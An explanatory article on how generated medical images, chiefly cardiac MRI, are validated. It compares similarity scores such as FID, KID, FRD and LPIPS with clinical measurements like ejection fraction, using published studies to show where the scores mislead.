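# Validating Generated Medical Images: Similarity Scores and Clinical Measurements

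## What generated medical images are used for and how hearts are measured

Doctors use X-ray, computed tomography (CT), ultrasound and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to see inside the body. Researchers now also train models to produce such images without a scanner, and these are called generated, or synthetic, medical images. Researchers mostly grade them with similarity scores, which measure how closely generated images resemble real ones. But doctors usually need specific information from a scan, such as the size of a heart chamber or the edge of a tumour. A good similarity score may or may not be evidence that an image can provide this information. If it is not, someone has to check the measurements and decisions directly, which takes more work and often needs data that are hard to get.

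The heart is a good test of generated images because doctors act on measurements from heart scans. Cine MRI records the beating heart as a short film, from which doctors can work out how much blood the heart pumps. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Frame, Full Heartbeat*, built a system called PhaseFlow3D that takes a single three-dimensional picture of a heart at its fullest and generates the whole beat in 30 frames. To learn which parts of the system mattered, they removed one part at a time, retrained the system, and tested each reduced version on 166 patients.

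One of those versions beat the complete system on four of five similarity scores. Its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a collection of generated images with a collection of real ones, was 1.95 against 2.02 for the complete system. Its LPIPS, which measures the distance between two images in the feature layers of a neural network, was 0.012 against 0.017. Lower is better on both. Only the score for whole films was slightly worse. But the hearts in these films hardly contracted. The error in ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the main pumping chamber expels in one beat, averaged 55 percentage points, against 13 for the complete system. A heart that never contracts has an ejection fraction of zero, so its error equals the patient's true ejection fraction. This version was a by-product of an experiment and nobody proposes to use it in a hospital, but a reader who looked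 only at FID and LPIPS would have chosen it over the complete system.

### How the models make images

Most current methods for generating images belong to one of three families. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other, one to produce images and the other to distinguish them from real ones. To build a diffusion model, researchers gradually add noise to real images and train a network to remove it. The network can then turn pure noise into a new image step by step. Flow matching trains a network to predict the direction of travel at every point on the way from noise to image, and usually needs fewer steps than diffusion.

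*Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis* (Khosravi, Purkayastha and colleagues, 2025) describes GANs as producing sharp images quickly but being prone to mode collapse, meaning that some kinds of case never appear in the output. Diffusion models cover more of the variety but take longer. *Synthetic Cardiac MRI Image Generation using Deep Generative Models* (Kumarasinghe, Devindi and colleagues, 2026) collects figures showing that one small heart slice takes about 2.3 seconds to generate by diffusion and 0.12 seconds by GAN. For a hospital that wants more examples of a rare disease, mode collapse is the more serious fault, since the rare cases are often the ones that go missing.

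### Whom the image shows

What a researcher can check depends on whether the image shows anybody.

Some generated images show no particular patient. *CardioDiT* (Seyfarth, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes a diffusion system that generates images of complete beating hearts from noise. There is no real heart for each generated one to match, so the team could only compare ejection fractions across populations. Real hearts in its public test data had a mean ejection fraction of 47.6 percent with a standard deviation of 17.1, and 50 generated hearts had a mean of 49.3 percent with a standard deviation of 15.1. This close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because a simpler model in the same comparison, which generated each slice of the heart separately, also had a mean near the real one, at 45.3 percent, even though its slices did not line up with each other. Seyfarth and colleagues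 call that model's ejection fractions physiologically uninterpretable.

Other models generate an image from a specification, such as a label ("pneumonia"), a phrase or the outline of an organ. Edirisooriya, Kawya and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Fidelity, Utility, and Privacy in Synthetic Cardiac MRI Generation*, first generated outlines of the two lower heart chambers and the muscle wall, then used three different models to fill in a realistic MRI slice around them. The outline fixes where the walls should be, so a researcher can check whether the finished image follows it. The image still doesn't show a real patient, so there is no real heart to compare it with.

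Some models predict an image of a specific patient from that patient's real data, such as a CT scan from an MRI scan or a heartbeat from one frame. Only this kind of output has a true answer for each patient, which is the scan that a scanner did record or would have recorded. Researchers can measure how much the prediction differs from the recorded scan.

Even when a true answer exists, the input may not contain it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one image of a full heart cannot determine how that heart will contract, so PhaseFlow3D also relies on patterns learned from other patients, including an average timing for the beat. The same group also made a two-dimensional version, PhaseFlow, which works from one frame of one slice. In a paper with the same main title, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) call that task ill-posed, and their system needs the patient's diagnosis to choose a typical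 timing for the disease. Films made this way lean towards what such hearts usually do, which is a problem because doctors are often looking for the patient whose heart behaves differently.

### What people do with them

The best-studied use is training other models. Expert annotation is slow and rare diseases provide few examples, so researchers generate extra images and train diagnostic or measuring programs on them. Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, found 160 studies of this practice published between 2020 and 2025. An image can be useful for training without accurately depicting any real person. *ECGFlowCMR* (2026), for example, describes heart films generated from real people's electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The films are used to pretrain diagnostic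 models, which does not require each film to match the heart of the person recorded.

Privacy is a related motive, because hospitals cannot freely share scans and generated ones might stand in for them. *Enhancing Privacy* (2025) describes such data as anonymous "in principle", but in practice a model can memorise its training images and reproduce them. Edirisooriya and colleagues tested for this with an attack that predicts whether a given real scan was in the training set. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy, the attack scored between 0.58 and 0.60 on their three models. They regard these scores as safe, though they are slightly better than guessing.

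Filling in missing scans is the most established clinical use of generated images. To plan radiotherapy, doctors need to know how tissue will absorb radiation, which a CT scan shows and an MRI scan does not. Software can predict the CT from the MRI, sparing the patient a scan. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Image Assisted Radiation Oncology*, several treatment systems that work this way have entered routine use at multiple institutions. *Evaluation of AI‐based segmentation and synthetic CT generation* compared predicted and real CT scans of prostate patients point by point. The researchers also planned treatment on each patient's real CT and recalculated the radiation dose on the predicted one.

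A full brain tumour examination uses four types of MRI picture. When one is missing, the system in *Towards Personalized Multi-Modal MRI Synthesis across Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) generates it, and the researchers test whether a program can then outline the tumour as well as it does with all four real pictures. In *A Systematic Benchmark of Intraoperative Ultrasound-to-MR Synthesis for Brain Tumour Surgery* (2026), the model predicts an MRI scan from ultrasound taken during the operation. The researchers ran outlining programs trained on real MRI on the predicted scans, because point-by-point scores do not show whether an image preserves enough anatomy to be useful.

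Simulated trials use artificial patients in place of real ones. VICTRE, an example given in *Digital Representation of Patients as Medical Digital Twins*, compared two kinds of breast X-ray by having a computer reader look for cancer in 31,055 synthetic images of one kind and 27,960 of the other. It made these images by simulating anatomy and X-ray physics, without a trained generator, but generated images could be used the same way. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes virtual patients ranging from wholly synthetic populations to digital twins, which are models fitted to one real person. Like generated images, then, virtual patients may or may not represent a real person.

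Teaching looks like the least demanding use, and general-purpose chatbots have done badly at it. Reith, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2026), in *Widely available, general-purpose generative AI applications for radiology education*, asked GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 220 images of emergencies in children's brains, heads and necks. Eight pediatric radiologists rated the images, and only 19 received a majority vote as fit for teaching. Some showed rib-like bones around the brain. The images date from August to November 2025, and neither program was built for medical images, so the result is weak evidence of how specialised generators or newer models would do.

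### Measuring a heart

The heart has four chambers. The two atria, at the top, receive blood, and the two ventricles below them pump it out, the right ventricle to the lungs and the left to the rest of the body. The heart's muscular wall is called the myocardium. The ventricles relax and fill during diastole, then squeeze during systole. They are fullest at end-diastole and emptiest at end-systole. Among the 255 people whose scans trained PhaseFlow3D, end-systole came on average 40 percent of the way through the beat. In those with dilated cardiomyopathy, a disease that leaves the heart enlarged and weak, it came at about 46 percent.

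An MRI scan usually images the ventricles in crosswise slices 8 to 10 millimetres thick. Someone marks the cavity on each slice to measure its area. Multiplying that area by the distance between slices gives a volume, and adding the volumes from all slices gives the volume of the chamber. For example, a cavity of 15 square centimetres on slices one centimetre apart contributes 15 millilitres. A single slice gives only an area and cannot show how much the heart shortens along its length, which is part of how it pumps.

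The volume at end-diastole is the EDV and the volume at end-systole the ESV. Ejection fraction follows from the two:

EF = (EDV − ESV) / EDV

A left ventricle that holds 120 millilitres of blood when full and 50 after it contracts pumps out 70 millilitres, so its ejection fraction (EF) is 70 / 120, or 58 percent. Wang and colleagues put normal hearts at roughly 55 to 70 percent. Because EF is a ratio, it doesn't measure the ventricle's size. A ventricle that goes from 240 millilitres to 100 has the same EF but pumps twice as much blood per beat. A check on EF alone would therefore miss a generated heart with the right EF and the wrong volumes.

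All of these numbers depend on segmentation, which means labeling the pixels that belong to a structure such as the cavity of the left ventricle. Experts do this by hand, or a network trained on their segmentations does it automatically. The usual way to compare two segmentations is the Dice score, which is twice the area (or volume) they share divided by the sum of their sizes. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical segmentations.

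A high Dice score does not guarantee an accurate ejection fraction. If a program marks the end-systolic cavity of the example heart as 60 millilitres, including all of the true 50, Dice is 2 × 50 / (60 + 50), or 0.91, but the ejection fraction drops from 58 percent to 50, out of the normal range. A program could also assume that the heart never moves and reuse the end-diastolic outline at end-systole, which gives an ejection fraction of zero. If the emptied cavity lies wholly inside the full one, Dice is still 2 × 50 / (120 + 50), or 0.59. Wang and colleagues reused the outline this way on 30 real patients and got 0.62, and the motion that PhaseFlow3D predicted raised the score only to 0.71. The reused outline scores higher on a weak heart, reaching 0.89 by the same arithmetic when the ejection fraction is 20 percent.

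The segmentation network used to measure the heart also introduces error. When Wang and colleagues ran theirs on real scans, its ejection fractions differed from those based on expert outlines by 5.5 percentage points on average.

### What it means to validate an image

Validating a generated image means gathering evidence that it serves a stated use, so it can't be done without specifying the use. *Complementary roles of virtual and real trials in medicine* similarly considers whether each form of evidence is fit for its intended purpose. Khosravi and colleagues describe a model that predicts how a patient's hip X-ray will look after joint replacement. Surgeons rated the predicted images as more anatomically accurate than the real ones taken after surgery. That may be fine for planning an operation or teaching what a good result looks like, but it is a warning sign if the images are used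 as forecasts, since some real operations turn out less well than the images show.

PhaseFlow3D's performance varied across three uses. Wang and colleagues replaced every real end-systolic image in a segmentation network's training set with a generated one, and the network's Dice score on real scans fell only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.887. They then trained a program to sort patients into five diagnostic groups by heart shape. Its balanced accuracy (the average success rate across the groups) was 0.73 with shapes from real scans and 0.53 with shapes from generated films, compared with 0.20 for guessing. When the complete system was used to estimate individual patients' ejection fractions, it was off by 13 percentage points on average, which is the difference between 58 percent and 45 percent.

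## FID: comparing two collections of images

The version of PhaseFlow3D whose hearts hardly contracted could still beat the complete system on FID because FID does not compare each generated heart with the patient it is meant to show.

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) to track how well GANs were learning to imitate photographs. They tested it by adding noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls to pictures of celebrities, and FID rose steadily with the amount of distortion. Medical researchers later adopted the score, usually keeping the original network, which was trained on photographs.

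### The calculation

The researcher passes every image through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort everyday photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 classes. For each image, the researcher keeps the 2,048 numbers produced by the network's last pooling layer, called the image's features, and ignores the predicted class. No feature stands for a measurement such as wall thickness, but similar images tend to have similar features.

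The next step is to summarise each set. For the real images, the researcher calculates the average of every feature, written μr, and a covariance matrix, Σr. This is a table with 2,048 rows and columns that records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. The generated images get their own average and table, μg and Σg. The individual images play no further part, and the score follows from the four summaries:

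FID = |μr − μg|² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

The first term is the squared difference between the two averages for each feature, summed over all features. In the second term, Tr (the trace) is the sum of the numbers along a table's diagonal. If the two tables are identical, (ΣrΣg)^½ equals the same table, so everything inside the brackets cancels and the term is zero.

FID depends on the correlations between features as well as on each feature's average and variance. Suppose there were only two features, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in both sets. In real images they tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9, while in generated images one tends to rise as the other falls, with a correlation of −0.9. Checked one at a time, the features match perfectly, but the FID is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.87, or about 2.26.

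With a single feature the formula shrinks to something easy to do by hand, where σ is the standard deviation:

(μr − μg)² + (σr − σg)²

The Fréchet distance can be computed for any measurement. For the ejection fractions of Seyfarth and colleagues' real and generated hearts, it is (47.6 − 49.3)² + (17.1 − 15.1)², or 6.9.

Both formulas give the exact distance between two bell curves (Gaussian distributions). Heusel and colleagues assumed that the features follow such a curve and kept only the mean and covariance "for practical reasons". Differences between the two sets that don't change the mean or covariance don't affect FID.

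### Two cases where the distance is zero

A program that has to produce a heart scan for each of 1,000 patients could give every patient another patient's real scan. The outputs would be the same 1,000 images in a different order, so the means and covariances would be identical and FID would be zero, the best possible score. But each patient's scan would show someone else's chamber volumes and ejection fraction. If ejection fractions followed a bell curve with the standard deviation in Seyfarth and colleagues' real data, two patients picked at random would differ by about 19 percentage points on average, which would be the program's typical error.

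A model can drift towards this program's behaviour without anyone intending it. If it ignored the patient's input and generated a realistic heart at random, it would do well on FID for the same reason. The shuffle does no harm for images that aren't meant to show a particular patient, such as teaching examples.

Researchers have run a version of this experiment on tissue slides, which they cut into small tiles because of their size. FID on tiles pools the tiles from all the slides. In *HistoFID*, a study from the company Turocrates.ai, Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) built two groups of slides that contained the same mix of tiles overall but divided it among the slides in opposite ways. Pooled tile distance cannot detect that difference. When they used a network that turns a whole slide into one list of features, the distance rose about 320-fold. The equivalent for hearts would be one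 list per patient instead of one per slice. That could reveal a heart pieced together from several people's slices, but the distance would still be zero if a complete heart were assigned to the wrong patient.

The second case needs only one measurement. Suppose half of the real patients have an ejection fraction of 40 and the other half 60, so the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 10. The generated values follow a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation. The distance is (50 − 50)² + (10 − 10)² = 0, even though about 38 percent of the generated patients fall between 45 and 55 and none of the real ones do. The real patients divide clearly into weak and normal hearts, but the generated patients have no such gap between the two groups.

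This example does not prove that FID would miss the same fault in actual scans, because Inception's features are complicated functions of the image, and a change in the shape of one measurement could well shift the average of some of them. Still, two different distributions can have an FID of zero. The features also do not follow a bell curve, since they are never negative and about 2 percent of them are typically exactly zero, as Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) point out in *Demystifying MMD GANs*.

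### Sample size and the real-versus-real baseline

Two sets of real images from the same source should have an FID of zero, but in practice they never do, because any two samples have slightly different averages. The formula squares these differences, so they add up where they might otherwise cancel.

Ejection fractions show the size of the effect. If two groups of 50 real patients are drawn from one bell-shaped population with a standard deviation of 17.1, the expected distance between them is about 17.5, even though they differ only by chance. Seyfarth and colleagues' 50 generated hearts were 6.9 from the real ones, which is within what chance alone would produce, and detecting a moderate fault would take many more hearts. With 5,000 patients in each group, the expected distance falls below 0.2.

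FID needs many images because each covariance matrix it estimates has about 2.1 million distinct entries. Heusel and colleagues therefore generated 50,000 images for each calculation. Bińkowski and colleagues compared the training and test photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. With 10,000 images, FID was still about 8.1 and falling as the number of images grew. Medical collections are usually much smaller. In *M3-Score*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026) compared real brain MRI slices with slices from one diffusion model, changing only the number of images. FID averaged 169.5 with 25 images in each set, 112.0 with 100 and 67.3 with 500.

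The size of the error also depends on the model, so always using the same number of images does not solve the problem. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that model A can score better than model B only because A's error is smaller. Bińkowski and colleagues constructed a case with 2,048 features in which FID estimates from 50,000 samples reliably ranked two models in the wrong order. Repeated estimates agreed closely with each other, so the small spread between runs did not mean the ranking was right.

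Chong and Forsyth's remedy is to extrapolate the score to an infinite number of images. The underlying rule, from Bhat and colleagues, is that the expected score equals the true distance plus c/N, where N is the number of images in each set and c depends on the features. Scores plotted against 1/N should therefore lie on a straight line that meets the vertical axis at the true distance. For Nishankar and colleagues' brain scans, a line through the scores at 200 and 500 images meets that axis near 53. The same line predicts 332 at 25 images, about twice the score they found, so the rule breaks down in very small samples, and 53 is only a rough estimate.

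The number of images can also overstate the amount of independent data when many come from the same patient, because neighbouring slices are nearly identical. Nishankar and colleagues therefore took one slice from each of 500 people. When they instead picked real slices in filename order, their two real sets came from different hospitals, and the test found a difference between them.

To interpret an FID score, a researcher needs to know what score real images would get. The usual way is to split the real collection in two, calculate the distance between the halves and divide the generated set's score by it. This can change which model looks better. Woodland, Castelo and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, trained generators on several medical collections. Their basic chest X-ray model had a better (lower) FID than their basic liver CT model,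 5.01 against 8.72. But two halves of the real X-ray collection were only about 0.4 apart, against 5.9 for the liver scans. The X-ray model's score was therefore 12.5 times the distance between the real halves, while the liver model's was only 1.5 times.

The baseline can also mislead. Another of the liver models scored 0.78, meaning its images were closer to the real scans than the two halves of the real scans were to each other. Yet doctors took only 34 percent of its images for real, where guessing would give 50 percent. The baseline was probably too high, because the halves are smaller than the sets used for the score, and smaller samples inflate the distance. Bhat and colleagues avoided this problem by using 25,000 tiles in each set for every comparison.

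Even with all of this under control, two laboratories can get different scores for the same images. One cause, according to *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, is that software libraries use different functions to shrink images to fit the network, which can change FID greatly. For medical images, how researchers rescale the brightness also matters, as Osuala, Skorupko and colleagues (2023) found in *medigan*, a library of ready-made medical image generators. A published FID is therefore useful for comparing models within a paper but nearly useless across papers.

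### KID

Bińkowski and colleagues proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) as a way round the sample-size problem. It uses the same Inception features but never fits a bell curve. For any two images with feature lists x and y, it calculates a similarity, called a kernel:

k(x, y) = (x·y / d + 1)³

Here x·y is the sum of the products of matching features and d is the number of features, 2,048. KID is the average similarity between pairs of real images, plus the average between pairs of generated images, minus twice the average between a real image and a generated one. If the sets come from the same source, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. Because no image is paired with itself, the errors of small samples cancel on average, and the estimate can fall slightly below zero. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, KID was essentially zero with 2,000 images, while FID was still large.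 Bińkowski and colleagues proved that FID has no unbiased estimator, so no such correction exists for it.

An unbiased score can still be noisy. Nishankar and colleagues propose M3-Score, which is related to KID. Its average changed by a factor of only 1.05 between 25 and 500 images, compared with 2.52 for FID. But with 100 images, M3-Score varied by 6.7 percent from one draw to the next, compared with 3.6 percent for FID. For a small comparison within one study, FID may be the steadier choice, provided that the two models' errors are similar.

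KID cubes the similarity, so it compares skewness, or lopsidedness, as well as mean and variance. For the patients at 40 and 60, KID applied to that one measurement would still be zero, because both distributions are symmetrical and so have zero skewness. M3-Score uses a different type of kernel, for which the true distance is zero only if the distributions are identical, so it would separate them given enough patients. None of these scores can detect the shuffled hearts, because they all compare sets and the sets are the same.

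### Which network should supply the features

A network trained on photographs of animals and furniture seems poorly suited to evaluating heart scans. Osuala and colleagues replaced it with one trained on RadImageNet, a collection of about 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images. The resulting score later became known as RadFID. Khosravi and colleagues say such networks capture the statistics of radiology images better, but note that medical imaging has no universally accepted feature extractor.

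Woodland and colleagues tested whether the replacement helps. They trained four generators, all GANs of the StyleGAN2 type, on each of four collections (chest X-rays, liver CT, brain MRI and cine MRI of the heart). For each collection, one generator used no method for stretching limited training data, and the other three used ADA, APA and DiffAugment, respectively. The researchers then calculated the Fréchet distance for all sixteen generators with eleven feature extractors. Four network designs each came in a photograph-trained and a radiology-trained version, and three more were trained only on photographs. Five specialists with medical degrees looked at 20 images for each generator, half of them real, said which were real and rated how realistic each one looked.

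The rankings from photograph-trained extractors mostly matched each other and the doctors' judgments, while those from radiology-trained extractors matched neither. On liver CT, DiffAugment came first on every human measure, but the radiology-trained extractors ranked it among the worst. On chest X-rays, a radiology-trained Inception network ranked the generator that used no extra method first, although a thoracic radiologist saw obviously distorted anatomy in its images.

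The cardiac MRI results are less one-sided. The table below gives each generator's distances divided by the real-versus-real baseline, and its last row gives the share of generated images that doctors took for real. All the numbers come from Woodland and colleagues.

| | No extra method | ADA | APA | DiffAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, photographs | 49.7 | 21.0 | 31.2 | 15.9 |
| Inception, radiology | 26.6 | 10.2 | 14.1 | 12.1 |
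| ResNet50, photographs | 86.5 | 31.7 | 54.4 | 23.6 |
| ResNet50, radiology | 19.0 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 15.3 |
| DenseNet121, photographs | 87.5 | 36.0 | 56.7 | 27.2 |
| DenseNet121, radiology | 32.5 | 13.0 | 17.5 | 10.5 |
| Taken for real by doctors | 34% | 38% | 28% | 44% |

All seven photograph-trained extractors ranked DiffAugment first, as the doctors did. With the radiology-trained extractors, one of three generators ranked first, depending on the extractor. Every extractor ranked the generator with no extra method last, whereas the doctors ranked APA last.

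The evidence is thinner than the paper's conclusion suggests. Its main result is that SwAV, an extractor trained on photographs, "significantly" matched the doctors' ratings across all sixteen generators. But the correlation was 0.475 with a p-value of 0.064, above the 0.05 threshold that Woodland and colleagues had set for that test. The doctors' judgements also varied with the test. Three radiologists who ranked the chest X-ray generators put DiffAugment first and the one with no extra method third, but the two tied in the real-or-generated test. The doctors judged whether single slices looked real, and no one measured the ventricles.

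Conference reviewers asked why the paper covered only one type of generator. Woodland and colleagues replied in 2024 that adding more would have overburdened the doctors, and that the distance depends on the images, not the model that produced them. They suspected that networks trained to find disease focus too much on small regions to judge a whole image. They thought medical extractors might work if they were self-supervised, meaning trained on images without labels. They advised testing any extractor before relying on it, which is sensible whichever side is right.

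### Radiology features without a trained network

In *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)*, Konz, Osuala and colleagues (2024) replaced learned features with radiomic features, which radiologists have long used to describe scans. These are fixed formulas for properties such as the spread of brightness or how often two shades of grey occur side by side. FRD uses 464 of them, following published standard definitions. It calculates some on the original image and others after filters have separated coarse detail from fine. It then rescales each feature by its average and spread in a reference set, so that no feature dominates because of its units, and takes the logarithm of the Fréchet distance. Because the features are readable, a researcher can look up which ones changed. But FRD calculates them over the whole image, without outlining any organ, so a wrong chamber volume would affect it only indirectly.

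Konz and colleagues compared FRD with human ratings of 90 synthetic mammograms. Two breast radiologists and a surgical oncologist rated how real each image looked on a six-point scale. A good distance should fall as the ratings rise, because more realistic sets should be closer to real ones. FRD did fall, with a correlation of about −0.65. FID rose with the ratings, and RadFID had an even stronger positive correlation, which fits Woodland and colleagues' finding about radiology-trained networks. However, the 90 images gave only six data points, one for each combination of hospital collection and viewing angle. With six points, a correlation must reach about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant at the 5 percent level, and FRD's did not.

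They also tested whether each distance predicts how well networks perform on the generated images. Six programs converted scans from one type to another, for example spine MRI to CT, and networks trained on real scans of the target type then performed tasks on the converted scans, such as outlining bone or detecting a tumour. Across tasks, the average correlation between distance and performance was −0.43 for FRD, −0.36 for RadFID and −0.17 for both FID and KID. On the spine scans, the program with the best FID and KID produced images that had visibly lost bone structure, and the outlining network did worst on them. On the outlining tasks alone, leaving out a small abdominal collection, RadFID had the strongest correlation at −0.70, followed by FRD at −0.58 and FID at −0.34.

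This last result complicates the case against medical extractors. RadFID was the worst predictor of doctors' opinions of the mammograms but the best predictor of whether a network could find the edges of an organ. Woodland and colleagues tested only agreement with doctors' opinions. An extractor may be bad at predicting whether a scan looks real and still respond to the anatomy that a measurement depends on. The correlations come from only six programs per collection, so they are suggestive at most, and even a correlation of −0.70 leaves about half of the variation in performance unexplained.

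Unlike FID and RadFID, which drifted, FRD stayed stable with as few as ten images, probably because a small number of its features account for most of the distance. Like an FID score, an FRD score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other models measured against the same reference set.

### Replies from 2025 and 2026

*Metrics that matter* (2025) mostly supports the sceptics. It reports that most such scores depend heavily on the choice of extractor, and that Med3D, another medical network that researchers had used instead of Inception, may give unstable results.

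Nishankar and colleagues followed the suggestion to use a self-supervised medical extractor, RadioDINO. It was trained without labels on RadImageNet, the same collection used to train the extractors that did badly in Woodland and colleagues' tests. They measured how far each brain MRI slice lay from the centre of the real slices, then calculated how often a generated slice lay further out than a real one. The result was 0.819 with RadioDINO's features and 0.555 with Inception's, where guessing would give 0.5.

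The gap is large, but it does not settle the dispute, because the two studies use opposite criteria. Nishankar and colleagues say their real and generated slices are hard to tell apart by eye, so an extractor that agreed with doctors' eyes should score near 0.5, as Inception did. RadioDINO's features differ between real and generated slices in some way that people cannot easily see. The difference might be a fault in the anatomy or a harmless trace of how the model makes images. The study had no expert readers and did not compare M3-Score with FRD. FID and M3-Score agreed on the cruder task of ranking three sets of generated images from closest to furthest.

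Bhat and colleagues found the same dependence in tissue images. They calculated the distance between two halves of one real collection with six extractors, five of them trained on tissue, and the results ranged from 5.9 to 175.2. Dividing by this baseline removed most of the disagreement, but what remained still mattered. When they compared real slides from two different sources, the distance was 16 to 17 times the baseline with three extractors but only 7 to 8 times with the other three. When they scored two generators of tissue images, the same one scored better with five of the six extractors, by a wide margin with one and narrowly with others, but not with the sixth.

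Some researchers now use the distance to train generators as well as to grade them. *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (2026) describes adjusting a generator to reduce the distance directly. In its experiments, extractors suited to the body part and type of scan worked better for training, which doesn't necessarily make them better for judging images. Training this way also makes judging harder, because a generator that has learned to reduce the distance in one network's features will naturally score well on that network. Anyone grading it needs a different extractor or a measurement that played no part in the training.

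## LPIPS and expert readers: whether an image looks right

LPIPS compares images in pairs, so a researcher can compare each generated image with the patient's own real scan. An image of someone else's heart will then score worse than a correct prediction, whereas FID cannot detect such a swap. It is harder to tell what an LPIPS score means for a clinical measurement, because LPIPS imitates how people compare small patches of photographs.

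### From two images to one number

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, built LPIPS on networks trained to classify photographs, such as AlexNet and VGG. To compare two images, a researcher runs both through the same network and keeps the activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. In each layer, the activations form a coarse grid over the image, with a list of numbers at every position, one per channel. Each channel responds to some pattern, such as an edge or a texture in the early layers and a larger shape in the later ones. With VGG, LPIPS uses five layers.

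The next step rescales every list to length 1. Suppose a layer had only two channels, and at one position the first image gave (3, 4) and the second gave (6, 8). Both become (0.6, 0.8), so the images agree at that position. Rescaling removes the overall strength of the response and keeps the proportions between channels. If the second image had given (4, 3), it would become (0.8, 0.6), and the squared differences would add up to 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

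LPIPS also gives each channel a weight, w, so that some channels count for more than others. If a and b are the rescaled values for the two images, the whole calculation is:

LPIPS = sum over layers of [average over positions of (sum over channels of (w × (a − b))²)]

Identical images score 0. Within a layer, every position counts equally in the average, whether it lies on the heart wall or in the black background.

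The weights come from human judgements. Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64-by-64-pixel piece of a photograph with two distorted copies, and asked which copy was closer to the original. Some copies were blurred, noisy or warped, and others came from programs that sharpen or colour images. The researchers collected 484,000 answers, which took people about three seconds each. They then kept the network fixed and fitted only the weights (1,472 for VGG) to predict people's choices.

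Most of the benefit came from the networks, not from fitting the weights. Averaged over six test sets, people agreed with one another 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Pixel error matched people's judgments 63.2 percent of the time and SSIM 63.1 percent. Three networks trained on photographs reached 67.0 to 68.9 percent before anyone fitted weights. On the output of real image-processing programs, the fitted weights added only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points.

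Zhang and colleagues used small patches so that people would judge low-level resemblance without being influenced by the meaning of the whole picture. The judgements behind LPIPS therefore do not cover whether an organ is the right size, and they came from paid online workers, not doctors.

### PSNR and SSIM

Two older scores also compare a generated image with the true one, but without a trained network. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is 10 × log10(MAX² / MSE), where MSE is the squared brightness error averaged over all pixels and MAX is the largest possible brightness. A higher PSNR is better, but the score depends on how researchers scale the scans, because doubling MAX while the errors stay the same adds 6 decibels. SSIM (structural similarity index measure) slides a small window over both images, compares the average brightness, contrast and pattern inside it, and averages the results.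 Identical images score 1. Blurring an image changes its pixel error little, although people find it very noticeable. Zhang and colleagues add that SSIM's designers did not intend it for large geometric distortions, and a chamber of the wrong size is a geometric error.

PSNR and SSIM remain common in medical work. *Agreement of Image Quality Metrics with Radiological Evaluation* (2024) mentions two studies in which they agreed less with radiologists' ratings than other reference-based scores did. It also warns of "metric-picking", because no score responds to every kind of fault and the field has no standard. Nishankar and colleagues point to MRI, CT and X-ray cases in which PSNR and SSIM misjudged quality, sometimes by missing local structural errors. According to *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), researchers rarely check such scores against expert judgement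 in clinical imaging.

### When a high LPIPS is good

The LPIPS distance between a predicted scan and the patient's real scan should be low. PhaseFlow3D's LPIPS scores measure this distance. Researchers also calculate LPIPS between pairs of generated images, but there they want it to be high. A model with mode collapse produces near-copies, which score close to zero, so researchers treat a high average as a sign of diversity.

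But broken images also differ from one another. In *Diverse COVID-19 CT Image-to-Image Translation with Stacked Residual Dropout*, Lee and Chin (2022) trained a GAN to add signs of COVID-19 to lung scans and wanted several different results from each scan. They increased the randomness inside the network and measured LPIPS between the results to see how diverse they were. One version scored 0.141, about twice as high as the others, but it also had the worst FID of its group, and large patches of noise covered its images.

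Ahn, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Volumetric Conditioning Module to Control Pretrained Diffusion Models for 3D Medical Images*, found the same problem in brain MRI. They started from BrainLDM, a diffusion model trained on 31,740 scans. Its images had an average LPIPS of 0.340. A model they trained from scratch on only 50 scans produced noisy, severely damaged brains and scored 0.476. If a higher LPIPS is taken to mean more diversity, the damaged brains rank best in the comparison.

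FID was worse for that model, at 92.4 against 84.5 for BrainLDM, but it did not reveal milder damage. After the team continued BrainLDM's training on the 50 scans, its images had noisy white matter but a slightly better FID of 83.6. The team also replaced the outline of the brain's fluid-filled ventricles with a sphere, a deliberately impossible request. Their system drew the sphere and destroyed nearby structures such as the brain stem. These images had an FID of 81.4, better than BrainLDM's, and an LPIPS of 0.331, nearly the same as BrainLDM's. The team concluded that the two scores are insufficient for synthetic medical images.

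The paper marks higher LPIPS as better, which can reverse a ranking. In its main results, when the models had to follow given outlines of the brain, the proposed system, trained on 500 scans, reached a Dice score of 0.931 against those outlines and an LPIPS of 0.193. A model trained from scratch on 10 scans reached a Dice score of only 0.412 and an LPIPS of 0.492. If higher LPIPS is read as better, the system that followed the anatomy most closely looks like one of the worst.

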